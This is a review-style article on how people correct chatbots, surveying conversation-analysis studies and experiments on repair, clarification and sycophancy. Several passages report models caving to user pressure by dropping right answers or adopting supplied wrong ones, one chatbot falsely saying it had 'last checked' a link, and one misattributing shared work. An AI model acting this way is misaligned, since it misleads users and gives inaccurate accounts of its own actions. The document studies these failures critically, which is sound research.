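Users who correct a chatbot usually reject its answer and supply a better one, but they can do the first without the second. The asteroid user did both, as did a user in another of the six conversations. A user discussing the hymn "Babylon Is Fallen", however, repeatedly told the chatbot it was wrong without giving the right answer. Erdal draws on research on human talk suggesting that speakers who withhold the answer hold the other speaker responsible for knowing better, and often force them to ask for it. The chatbot guessed again several times and eventually asked the user for the lyrics.

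### Studies of earlier machines

Conversation analysis is closely related to ethnomethodology, a field founded by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that studies how people make sense of everyday life. In one of Garfinkel's experiments, people asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but people treated them as considered replies and often explained what the counsellor had meant.

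Garfinkel also worked with the early chatbot ELIZA and a related program, LYRIC, between 1967 and 1969, as Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) describe in *Machine Down*. ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought that people who treated it as if it understood them were deluded. Garfinkel thought they were using the same methods they use to make sense of anyone, and he disrupted the programs to make those methods visible. Both views can be right, because a user can make sense of ELIZA's questions with these methods and still be wrong to think the program understood.

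In 1987 Lucy Suchman published a study of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The machine could detect a few actions, such as pressing a button, but not the users' talk or confusion. By comparing what the users were doing with what the machine could detect, Suchman could see how it came to give instructions for a situation the users weren't in.

Later research dealt mostly with speech. A review that Erdal cites covered more than fifty studies of people using AI. Of these, 27 were about social robots, 13 about voice interfaces, and only two about chatbots, neither of which was based on a language model. Tisserand and colleagues (2024) studied a robot in a university library and traced some of its failures to poor handling of the way each turn in a conversation depends on earlier ones.

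In another study that Erdal describes, a robot called Pepper gave older people a health survey, and miscommunication occurred in all 36 interviews. One person answered a question with "a ten" and got no response. They then tried "ten", which Pepper registered as "naught". When Pepper asked again, they said "nine". This allowed the interview to continue, but the survey results alone would not show that the person had chosen this answer because the machine might accept it.

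In *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?*, Korbut (2023) analysed the openings of 100 calls to a telephone chatbot at a Russian city's call centre. The chatbot greeted callers, introduced itself as a virtual operator and asked "What is your question?" In 26% of the calls, the caller then said nothing for at least four seconds, which prompted the chatbot to say "Please, don't be silent."

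The callers' behavior after the silence suggested different reasons for it. One caller said "hello" twice, as people do when they think the other person should be speaking. Another breathed in, started a sentence, broke off and began again, which suggests trouble phrasing the question. A third muttered about the machine to someone else in the room and seemed to doubt that talking to it was worthwhile. An earlier version of the chatbot had used a beep to tell callers when to speak. The developers removed the beep and a long announcement to make the opening more natural, but the silences remained.

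The chatbot's silence also misled people. It waited four seconds before taking a turn, and one caller rephrased the same inquiry twice during these waits, apparently because she thought it hadn't understood her. The timing shows that she was repairing a problem that may not have existed, whereas an analyst who read only the wording might blame an unclear question.

### Correcting a language model

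Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, held short dialogues with GPT-3.5 to see how it dealt with misunderstandings. In one, the user reports dropping a violin on a bottle "and it broke". The chatbot assumed the violin had broken and didn't ask which object the user meant. Pütz and Esposito then edited the user's next turn several times and compared the replies.

When the user wrote "No, I did not mean the violin, the bottle broke", the chatbot apologised and correctly retold the accident. When the user mentioned only that there were now small pieces of glass, the chatbot switched to advice about broken glass without acknowledging that it had earlier replied about a broken violin. In a harder version, the user wrote that "the other thing broke" and mentioned the glass. The chatbot again identified the bottle but said it had been dropped, although the user had dropped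 the violin.

Pütz and Esposito conclude that a chatbot can take part in repair without understanding what the repair is about, and that its successes are accidental. They also asked GPT-3.5 whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. It answered no, changed to yes after "Are you sure?" and returned to no after "Are you now sure?" When they continued, it changed back to yes and kept that answer. On some topics, they could not talk it into a wrong answer.

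The dialogues show that an apology and a change of answer are poor evidence of understanding, but not that every success was an accident. In the harder version, the model still picked out the right object, although the mention of glass may have been enough for that. The published excerpts also give only one reply per wording, so readers can't tell a stable weakness from chance variation, and the model is now several generations old.

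A conversation in Erdal's collection shows the same pattern with a real user. The user asked GPT-3.5 for a paragraph on Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec, a Canadian case about a patient's right to end her own treatment. The chatbot wrote that the case was about a woman sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got much the same answer and left. Half a minute later, someone at the same IP address made the same request in a new conversation. This time the chatbot wrote that the case was about a 17-year-old whose parents had refused blood transfusions.

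The user objected that it was about the right to withdraw care. The chatbot agreed, and described a woman in a vegetative state whose husband wanted to remove her feeding tube. The user wrote "no she chose to withdraw care herself". The chatbot thanked the user and agreed again, but then said she had been in a coma and unable to make decisions. The user then pasted about 175 words that match a published source, and the chatbot paraphrased them.

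The chatbot began each reply to these corrections by accepting the correction, but one reply went on to contradict it. An annotator who labelled only whether the chatbot accepted each correction would miss the contradiction. The conversation also has two repairs that don't look like repairs. One is the fresh start, which cleared the earlier wrong answers from the context. Later, the chatbot wrote that Nancy B.'s parents had opposed her decision, although the pasted text said that her family had come to accept it. The user made the other repair by asking for a version that left out the family, without objecting to the error.

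### What non-expert users try

*A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (Okada, 2024) examines 58 conversations with GPT-3.5, submitted by 45 people in the United States who already used chatbots but did not work or study in computing or AI. Okada read the transcripts three times, first taking open notes, then identifying conversational practices in part of the collection, and finally labelling every transcript for nine ways in which users explored what the chatbot could do. For comparison, she also labelled 58 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare and rank models' answers.

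| What the user does | Okada's participants | Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks what the chatbot is or can do | 26% | 0% |
| Praises or criticises a reply | 26% | 2% |
| Rephrases a request after a poor reply | 24% | 5% |
| Asks something that depends on the time or place | 24% | 5% |
| Checks that it can do something before asking for it | 22% | 0% |
| Asks about its feelings or tries to build rapport | 16% | 0% |
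| Quizzes it on something the user already knows | 14% | 12% |
| Disputes its use of a word | 9% | 0% |
| Refers back to earlier conversation | 5% | 0% |
| At least one of these | 72% | 21% |

Okada treats the Chatbot Arena visitors as experts and concludes that non-experts struggle more to work out what a chatbot can do. That is plausible, but the two groups also had different reasons for talking to a chatbot. Someone who visits a site to rank models has little reason to ask one who it is or how it feels. Quizzing, which is useful for ranking models, was about equally common in both groups.

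The quiz label is an example of interpreting a turn by looking at the next one. A question such as "What is Hello in spanish?" could be sincere or a test. Apart from trivial questions such as one-digit sums, Okada labelled a question as a quiz only if the user then assessed the answer, for example by writing "that's pretty good". This guards against guessing at the user's motives, but it misses users who tested the chatbot without commenting on the answer.

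In one exchange, a user asked for good bagel shops in Atlanta and got a list. The user then wrote "Did you know that bagel palace deli and bakery is closed?" The chatbot apologised for the outdated information and thanked the user for the correction. Okada points out that the thanks suggest the chatbot will retain the correction, which it may not. Another user opened with "hello again" and mentioned that they were "still working on my cover letter", as if the chatbot remembered an earlier session. The chatbot didn't correct them.

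Some of these misunderstandings have probably become rarer, because several current chatbots can search the web and keep notes between sessions. But a user still has to find out whether a particular chatbot can do either, and its own answer may be unreliable.

### Repair at work

In *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations*, Stevens, Korus-Du and Boden examined 21 chatbot conversations from various work settings. They found that repair involved much more than correcting factual errors. It also included changes of style, implicit signals and attempts to reframe the task. They used these findings to build a taxonomy of repair by both users and chatbots.

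| Part of the taxonomy | Number of types |
| --- | --- |
| What starts a repair: errors, dissatisfaction, apologies, shortcomings, implicit signals, added context | 6 |
| How a participant classifies the trouble | 6 |
| How they specify it | 3 |
| How they manage it | 7 |
| How the repair proceeds: step by step, by grounding, or by validating | 3 |

Stevens and colleagues argue that repair is an ordinary part of the work, not just a response to system failure. On their account, people and chatbots work out what counts as correct through the exchange. This fits tasks such as drafting an email, where users may not know what tone they want until they have seen a version they dislike. It fits questions about a museum's opening hours less well, because the exchange doesn't change when the museum opens.

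The taxonomy has 25 types and the study has 21 transcripts, so some types may rest on very few cases. It is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a picture of how often each occurs. The taxonomy is also so broad that it can be unclear whether a turn counts as a repair. One of Okada's participants asked for an email that sounded "nice and conversational" and then asked three more times for something more casual or less formal. These turns are repairs if the first draft ignored the original request and new requests if the user changed their mind on seeing it, but the wording is the same either way.

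*Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) studied 18 accounts that developers had published themselves about building software with AI, so it had no complete transcripts. In one account, the founder of a company that makes design software tried six written prompts without getting the screen he wanted. He then attached a wireframe, a simple sketch of the layout, and got a satisfactory result within two more attempts. In another, a beginner rebuilt a project three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken.

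Sato suggests that a repair is more likely to work immediately if it gives the model a "checkable condition", one that anybody could test the output against without asking the user for more information. The wireframe is checkable, unlike "something is broken". Four contrasts in the accounts fit this idea, but whoever judged whether a condition was checkable could also see whether the repair had worked, so the judgement wasn't blind.

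Two accounts describe what Sato calls an "integration bottleneck", where useful advice reaches a user who can't act on it. One user got two suggestions from a reviewer and carried out the one that could go straight into an instruction. The other suggestion needed a judgement the user couldn't make, and the user abandoned it. Sato presents the bottleneck as a possibility for further study, and two cases can't support a stronger claim. A chat log can hide this kind of problem. A user who can't read the code may not be able to identify the trouble source, so the log will show a vague complaint or a fresh start instead of a correction.

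Several developers wrote that errors they had corrected came back later. To test whether rewriting the software was enough to cause this, Sato set a condition in one turn, made an unrelated request in the next, and then checked whether the condition still held. It did in all 15 trials that could be judged. But even if the true failure rate were 18%, 15 trials would produce no failures about one time in twenty. The test also had only three turns, so it left out most of what happens in a long project.

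### Talking near a voice agent

Typed chat has clear turns, but a voice agent has to work out when the user has finished speaking. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) reports that most commercial voice agents did this by waiting for a silence. OpenAI hadn't published how ChatGPT's voice mode took turns, but its developer documentation suggested that it used the same method.

Rudaz and colleagues compared video from 2022 of museum visitors interacting with a Pepper robot and video from 2025 of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home while playing cards or reading the newspaper. In both settings, people adapted how they talked to the risk that anything they said might trigger an unwanted reply. ChatGPT was far better than Pepper at composing answers, but its users still had to manage when it spoke. Rudaz and colleagues suggest that better microphones may have made this harder,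 because the agent now picks up more of what people say.

An agent that treats every sound as a turn may stop and respond to an "uh huh". This affects grounding because the listener loses an easy way to show understanding.

A silence rule can also make a user's question look underspecified. Suppose a user says "When does the museum open", pauses, and is about to add "the maritime one". If the agent answers during the pause, it would seem from a written log without timings that the user had failed to name the museum.

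### A model that misreports the conversation

Bensen uses the term "trace mutation" for replies that misstate something said earlier while presenting it as settled. The paper describes two cases. One is the chatbot that later treated a plan to unify a software framework as a plan to abandon it, where Bensen thinks the content of an earlier turn changed. In the other, the reply misstated who had done something.

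Bensen and a model had been writing a document together, and Bensen asked whether "we" were "really sneaking a different section into methodology". The model replied that "you've been sneaking" theoretical material into it. Bensen argues that the model left itself out of the shared work just when responsibility came up. The change of pronoun is visible in the transcript and could matter to a team that uses its chat logs as a record of who decided what. But "you" could also refer loosely to the document's human author.

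Both excerpts end with the model's reply, so neither includes the next turn, where the user would show how they understood it. One person supplied, interpreted and coded the cases, so the paper is a case report. It gives other researchers something specific to look for, but it can't establish that trace mutation is a distinct kind of failure.

The proposed mechanism has even less support. Bensen suggests that the strong language about escaping today's mess drew the model's attention away from the plan for later. Part of the evidence is that several models explained the exchange that way when asked, but they were commenting on a transcript and had no record of the computation that produced the original reply.

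### Whether people converse with machines

Analysts disagree about whether people's exchanges with machines are conversation. Korbut describes an argument that they are not, made by Porcheron and colleagues, who studied the use of Amazon's Alexa at home. They argue that in human conversation, the next turn helps to settle what an utterance was. If someone answers a remark as though it were a question, the other person may accept that it has become one. When Alexa responded to an instruction as though it were something else, users treated the response as a fault to work around. Porcheron and colleagues therefore describe people as using a device during a conversation, not as conversing with it.

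Korbut replies that people also correct someone who mistakes a remark for a question, and nobody concludes that the two weren't conversing. He proposes that in a conversation, at least one participant must show an understanding of what the other does, and every action must make sense to at least one participant as part of the conversation. The machine must also follow basic procedures, such as one party speaking at a time. The Russian callers and their chatbot meet these conditions, even though the chatbot only matched keywords.

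But Garfinkel's random counsellor seems to meet them too. Korbut could accept this, since he thinks the human's understanding is what makes the exchange a conversation. But by that definition, an exchange can be a conversation whether or not the other side understood anything. Moore and Arar, whose work Korbut also discusses, apply a stricter test, in which a machine has to demonstrate an adequate interpretation of what the user is doing. Current language models would often pass this test where the call-centre chatbot would not, but it has to be applied to each reply separately. The chatbot that agreed with the correction about Nancy B. failed the test when it then described her as being in a coma.

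Someone trying to find the cause of an error needs to know which of the analysts' categories still work when one participant is a machine. Categories that depend on the order of turns transfer fairly well. For example, a user who writes "No, I did not mean the violin" is doing third-position repair, and an analyst can recognise it in the usual way.

Pütz and Esposito object that, strictly speaking, a chatbot has no third position, because the model processes the whole conversation afresh for every reply. That fairly describes how the model works, but "third position" describes what the user is doing, which is going back to repair an earlier turn.

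Categories that depend on commitments transfer less well. When a person apologises, thanks someone for a correction or promises to remember it, others can hold them to it later. The chatbot that thanked the bagel customer wasn't necessarily going to retain anything. Disputes over words, which can become long negotiations between people, also transfer less well. In all of Okada's cases the chatbot conceded at once, and it is hard to call that a negotiation when one side has no position to defend. When one user asked why it wrote "coriander leaves" instead of "cilantro", for example, it told them they were right and could use either word.

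These differences can also be a reason to study chatbots. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, in *Large language models in everyday life*, compare the spread of chatbots to a vast, natural version of Garfinkel's small experiments on how people make sense of things, which would make the transcripts mainly evidence about people.

### What counts leave out

Labeling each turn separately can hide what it does at that point in the conversation. One of Okada's participants wanted a word like "tittered" that sounded more nervous and less like laughter. After several unsuitable lists, the participant wrote "ah well. thank you". An automatic count might record the thanks as a sign of satisfaction, but after those lists, "ah well" is a sign that the participant had given up.

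The order of questions also matters. Two participants asked about the weather or the traffic, learned that the chatbot had no live data, and immediately asked something unrelated and easy, such as how many US presidents had resigned. Okada suggests that the failure made them check whether the chatbot could answer anything at all. The easy question would look like a change of subject if it were read on its own.

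Close reading can also show a user changing their idea of the problem. In the conversation that gave Erdal's thesis its title, a user asked GPT-3.5 for a link to a laptop's support page. When the link failed, the user quoted the error message and wrote "I think that link is wrong". When the next one failed, the user suggested trying the manufacturer's Japanese site. After a third failure, the user complained without giving any more information. A tally would show three reports of a broken link, but reading them in order shows the user going from describing the fault to suggesting a workaround to giving up on the chatbot.

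### Why transcripts can't give rates or causes

Erdal's 24 conversations can't show how often users contest errors, because Erdal found them by searching for corrections and apologies. That search would have missed users who left without complaining and users who believed a wrong answer. Okada gives percentages, but they describe volunteers, largely from her own circles and a survey-exchange site, who chose which chats to submit. Even in a random sample of 58 conversations, finding eight with a quiz question would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 25%.

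Larger samples would narrow such ranges, but they wouldn't show why a model produced an error. A chatbot's reply doesn't reveal how the model computed it, even when the user asks for an explanation and the reply gives one.

After the third broken link, the chatbot suggested that the address might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. In another of Erdal's conversations, the user began with a long prompt that told the chatbot to make up answers if it didn't know them. The chatbot then gave several addresses for downloading software, none of which worked. The user asked "Are these fake websites you made?" and the chatbot replied "You got me there!" The user took this as a confession and reproached the chatbot. But the reply would have fitted the accusation whatever had produced the addresses, so the opening prompt is better evidence about the cause.

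Analysts can still use a transcript to decide what to test. When the chatbot claimed that Nancy B.'s parents had opposed her decision, it was repeating a claim from two of its earlier replies, which were still in the context. Those replies may have misled it, as in the experiments where researchers deleted a model's earlier answers. Or it may have drawn on a common story about families and end-of-life care. Researchers could help to separate these explanations by regenerating the paragraph several times with the two replies and several times without them.

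## Experiments on how models respond to correction

A transcript records how a chatbot replied to one correction, but not how it would have replied if the user had worded the correction differently. Experimenters can test this by scripting the user's side. They give the same reply to thousands of the chatbot's answers and compare the results with those for another wording.

### Turning repair into a test

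To test how a model handles third-position repair, researchers need a question with two readings, a reply that takes the wrong one, and a correction.

*No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) presents the first large collection of this kind, with 3,305 examples. In one example, the user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, and the scripted reply names Elsa, who becomes queen. Crowd workers, told that the user meant the other sister, wrote corrections such as "no I mean the name of the younger sister".

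The researchers then compared GPT-3's answer after each correction with its answer to a clear version of the question. The two answers matched only 11.7% of the time, or 31.9% when the prompt included ten examples of corrections. The researchers left out questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer in the clear version, so a missing fact can't explain the mismatches.

Balaraman and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 often failed to interpret the correction. But they also asked it to rewrite the original question to reflect the correction, and two of them rated the rewrites 4.56 out of 5 on average for avoiding the misunderstanding. GPT-3 may therefore have understood many corrections and then answered inconsistently. The design is still useful even though GPT-3 is long obsolete, and *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) extends it to models that have to find the right place in a picture.

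### Challenging answers to maths problems

Lachenmaier and colleagues built their experiment on another idea from conversation analysis, that people can point to trouble more or less precisely. They used three follow-ups:

- "Are you sure?" signals a problem without locating it.
- "Are you sure that 460 is correct?" points to the model's answer, whatever it was.
- "Shouldn't it be 36?" proposes a replacement. The number was always 36, which was not the right answer to any of the problems.

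Five models received 2,511 solvable word problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones, for which the right response is to say there is no answer. The ranges in the table cover the three follow-ups.

| Model | Right at first, solvable | Right at first, unsolvable | Right answers kept, solvable | Wrong answers corrected, solvable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99.2% to 99.5% | About 5% to 10% |
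| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97.0% to 99.7% | About 5% to 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98.0% to 98.3% | 11.8% to 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63.1% to 92.2% | 62.1% at best |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 95% | 18% | 56.6% to 69.1% | 62% to 70% |

All five models gave wrong answers to most of the unsolvable problems. The prompt may have contributed by telling them to put a final answer in a box.

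Some of these wrong answers mentioned the flaw in the question. In one question, Faye arranges her pencils and crayons in 16 rows, with −6 crayons in each. GPT-4o wrote that the negative numbers suggested an error, treated them as positive and answered 96. Claude answered −96 without comment. An automatic classifier found that 42% of Phi-4's wrong answers to unsolvable questions mentioned the flaw, as did 70% of Claude's. These shares are rough, because the classifier learned from only 100 hand-labelled examples and was right 75% of the time. Still, a model that detects an impossible number and calculates anyway needs a different remedy from one that doesn't detect it.

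When challenged, GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, whether right or wrong. GPT-4o kept over 99% of its right answers to solvable problems, but also 72% to 73% of its wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its wrong answers but abandoned 31% to 43% of its right ones. The models made few mistakes on solvable problems, so the correction rates are based on small samples, only about 50 problems for Claude.

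Mistral kept 92% of its right answers when the follow-up repeated the answer, but only 64% when it just asked "Are you sure?" Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because the paper's rules would count a reply as incorrect if the model kept its answer but didn't put it in a box again. The shares of right answers kept also imply final accuracies above 60% for both Mistral and DeepSeek on the solvable problems, but an appendix reports 40% for Mistral and 37% for DeepSeek.

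The label "second-guesser", which the paper's title gives Claude, applies mainly to the unsolvable problems. Claude answered 36 to 1,127 of them after the follow-up "Shouldn't it be 36?", about 200 times as often as after the other follow-ups. The paper's percentages imply that at most about 580 of these answers replaced an earlier wrong answer, so more than 500 must have replaced a correct refusal. A user who suggests a number may have information missing from the problem, but Claude could not check that 36 was right.

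### Newer models and other wordings

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other three were already dated when the study came out. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested some newer models, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 harder maths and reasoning questions, and compared how the models responded to "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
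| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude abandoned 7% of its right answers when the user asked whether it was sure and 71% when the user said it was wrong. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern, abandoning 54% when asked and 23% when told it was wrong. These percentages are more useful than the paper's overall "robustness" score, which gives a model one point for correcting a wrong answer but also one point for abandoning a right one.

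Researchers call a model sycophantic when it goes along with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how user pressure changed the answers of eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge and took the difference, since a model asked to answer again may change its answer even when it isn't challenged. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer without a challenge up to 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems.

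The main test used 240 short moral stories without official answers, so it could measure how often models changed their answers but not whether those answers were wrong. Models that often gave in to a user who stated the opposite opinion were not especially likely to give in to one who only disputed the answer. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by 4.7. The increases for Haiku 4.5 were 13.1 and 21.7 points, and Opus 5's rate didn't change. A single sycophancy score would therefore not show which kind of pressure a model gives in to.

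Supplying an answer also has an effect separate from that of the challenge. To separate the two, Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, gave 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The model got 119 right and 81 wrong.

| What the user wrote next | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
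| The right answer, without calling the model wrong | 57 | 10 |
| A plausible wrong answer, without calling the model wrong | 1 | 77 |

The model tended to adopt whatever answer the user supplied. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in three small models. When the objection named an answer, the share of replies that matched the user's claim rose by 14 to 50 percentage points.

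The best current models can be much firmer. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), a student shows a correct solution to an engineering problem and insists that it is wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all disagree. Thirteen models rejected between 1.6% and 50.0% of correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves, and the leading models almost always accepted the student's work. *TrussTutor-Bench* didn't include neutral questions about correct work, so some rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

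### What a challenge can diagnose

When Saadat and Nemzer asked GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?", 78 answers changed between right and wrong, and 72 of those went from right to wrong. So a changed answer after a challenge doesn't show that the model could have answered correctly the first time.

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model was right, either. Out of every 100 unsolvable problems, GPT-4o at first got about 41 right and 59 wrong. It kept about 36 of the right answers and 44 of the wrong ones, so most of the answers it kept were wrong. An assistant that took "At nine" from last year's page may well read the same page again and repeat the mistake. An assistant that mistook a question about the museum's opening date for one about its daily hours may also stand by "At nine", which is correct for the hours but doesn't answer the question.

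A model may correct a wrong answer by luck. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. A model that changed every wrong answer at random would be right a third of the time. With replies limited to 96 tokens (words or word fragments), Qwen3 4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers, which luck could explain. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43%, more than random switching would produce. This suggests that room to reason helped it find answers it had missed.

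Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only if a is below c/(c + k). With the longer replies, Qwen3 4B started at 66% and abandoned 13.6% of its right answers, so it gained 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 percentage points. For Claude on Lachenmaier and colleagues' solvable problems, the break-even point is about 93% at best. Claude started at 98%, so challenges slightly lowered its accuracy even though it kept nearly all its right answers.

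When the user supplies the right answer, the model's agreement is very weak evidence that it had the fact stored. Tran retested the 81 questions that Qwen still got wrong after being asked once to answer again. Asking again in a fresh chat corrected none of them, while supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The model also adopted wrong answers, so it may have been copying whatever answer it was given.

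A challenge is a better diagnostic test if it doesn't name an answer, lets the model show its work, and is compared with a neutral follow-up. The written work can also help explain why a model changed its answer. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

### The quality of clarification requests

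A model can sometimes avoid having to be corrected by asking a question before it answers. Sadi and colleagues found that models seldom point out a missing referent unprompted. When models do ask a question, it may not help.

*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) sets out criteria for judging clarification. The model should recognise that the request is incomplete, ask about everything that is missing, phrase its questions clearly and briefly, need few turns, and end with a clarified question that matches what the user wanted. In the paper's test, an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both asked the questions and graded them, so the criteria are more useful than the scores.

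Automatic grading is only a rough substitute for human judgement. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), people and a language model rated clarifying questions from 0 to 5. Their scores had a correlation of 0.658, so one set accounts for only about 43% of the variation in the other. The questions were worse when the user's broad aim or unstated preferences were unclear, which is harder to resolve than a missing detail such as which museum the user means.

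Asking more questions isn't necessarily better. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) found that people working on a task seldom asked about ambiguous wording, mostly, it seemed, as a deliberate way to keep the conversation efficient. More often, they acted first and then asked whether they had done the right thing. Models, especially reasoning models, asked more questions, but the study didn't test whether the answers would have helped.

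How users feel about being asked clarifying questions is also a poor guide to the quality of the replies. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, but they rated the usefulness of the assistant's replies at 5.6 on average, compared with 5.4 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Ruptures in supportive conversations

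*FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy separately from suitable emotional validation, because a model that resists pressure can still respond badly to the person applying it. Under the baseline prompt, every model broke the rule about resisting pressure more often than any other sycophancy rule, from 54 of 390 conversations for Grok 4.6 to 178 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although Grok broke this rule least often, it had a high failure rate on validation.

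In psychotherapy, a "rupture" is a moment when the relationship between therapist and client becomes strained. The client may confront the therapist or quietly withdraw, even if neither has said anything false. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), one client describes a fight with her sister as hilarious and adds smiley faces. The problem is the mismatch between the fight and her cheerful tone, which fact-checking would not detect.

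The researchers adapted 21 such conversations from a manual for rating ruptures, with a chatbot as the therapist. Twenty-two mental health experts each read seven conversations and chose among 14 types of rupture. The experts chose the official label 55.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% for ChatGPT 5.4, 95.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Gemini 3.

This doesn't show that the models understood the clients better. The labels came from the manual, and experts who knew the manual's system agreed with its broader categories more often. In one conversation, every expert chose "minimal response" when the official label was "defensiveness", and the label may be as much at fault as the experts. The experts also considered things the short texts left out. One pointed out that brief answers might be a client's normal style and not a sign of withdrawal.

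The experts gave the models' proposed replies an average of 2.99 out of 5 for effectiveness. Several thought the replies were a reasonable first response, but a common complaint was that the models offered solutions too quickly. The experts also objected that the models assumed what clients felt instead of asking.

That rating has no human benchmark, because nobody scored the experts' own proposals in the same way. The experts also knew that the replies came from AI, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of using it in counselling. Their wider range of strategies is to be expected, since they could combine several while each model had to pick one from a list of ten. The detailed complaints are therefore more informative than the average score.

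The conversations were also fixed, so the study couldn't show whether any reply would have repaired the relationship. This limitation matters most when a client withdraws, because a client who answers "fine" and then stops writing never tells the chatbot what went wrong.

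## Coding failures in large collections of chat logs

Chat logs record how people use chatbots in conversations that researchers didn't arrange, and the largest collections hold millions of exchanges. Failures were fairly easy to recognise and count in logs from older customer-service chatbots, which displayed a message when they couldn't interpret a request. Language models seldom do this, so recent studies use other models to identify and classify failures in the logs.

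### Customer-service chatbots

Many customer-service chatbots match each message to a topic on a fixed list and send a prepared reply. In *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (2023), Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues examined 100 Dutch conversations with a public transport company's chatbot and found a breakdown in 69. The most common problem with a message's content was too much information (19 of 111 codes), followed by badly formed messages (10). The chatbot usually responded by offering to connect the customer to an employee (57 of 117 repairs) or asking them to rephrase (31).

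This scheme puts most of the fault in the customer's message. One customer explained that someone's aunt had symptoms and was waiting for a test, and asked to move a youth ticket to the next day. This message has too much information only if the chatbot can't handle two sentences of background. One researcher did all the coding, so the study has no measure of agreement between coders.

In a follow-up experiment, 150 people looked at screenshots of such breakdowns. They trusted the chatbot more when it offered an employee than when it asked for a rewording, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for age. The type of error made no significant difference.

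Braggaar, Kunneman and van Miltenburg (2025), in *Analyzing Patterns of Conversational Breakdown in Human-Chatbot Customer Service Conversations*, looked for warning signs in a much larger set of transport conversations. They searched a year of logs for two stock replies, one asking the customer to rephrase and one offering help from an employee. They then compared the 11,913 customer messages just before these replies with 11,913 messages from conversations without them.

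Messages before a breakdown averaged about 17 words, and the comparison messages averaged 9. Messages before a breakdown also had about three times as many common words that were missing from the chatbot's training phrases, and 2.7 times as many old-fashioned words. But individual messages varied so much that none of these features would predict a breakdown well. The comparison messages all came from the customer's first three turns, while the breakdowns came at turn 13 on average, so part of the difference may be due to the stage of the conversation.

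Searching for stock replies finds only the failures that the chatbot detected. If the chatbot mistook a question about a refund for one about a subscription and answered confidently, the search would miss the error. Such failures matter much more with language models, which can produce a fluent answer to almost anything.

### Who clarifies and who repairs

Shaikh and colleagues used their coding scheme for grounding to compare human-model conversations with conversations between people. The human-model conversations came from Bing Chat and WildChat, the public collection that Erdal also used. The conversations between people came from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns.

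| Measure | User and model | Two people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant turns that say more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User turns that repair a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User turns that reword an earlier request | 5% | 4% |

The figures for repairs and rewordings with models may be swapped. The paper describes the 10.7% rate of restarted sessions as higher than the rate of repair, which would be true if the repair rate were 5% but not if it were 18%.

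Models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the people who played the assistant. The paper's summary describes models as three times less likely than humans to clarify, but that figure compares models with their users, who have a different role. The models differed much more from the human assistants in other ways: they followed up less often and gave unrequested information more often. Some of this could come from the tasks, which Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge are not directly comparable.

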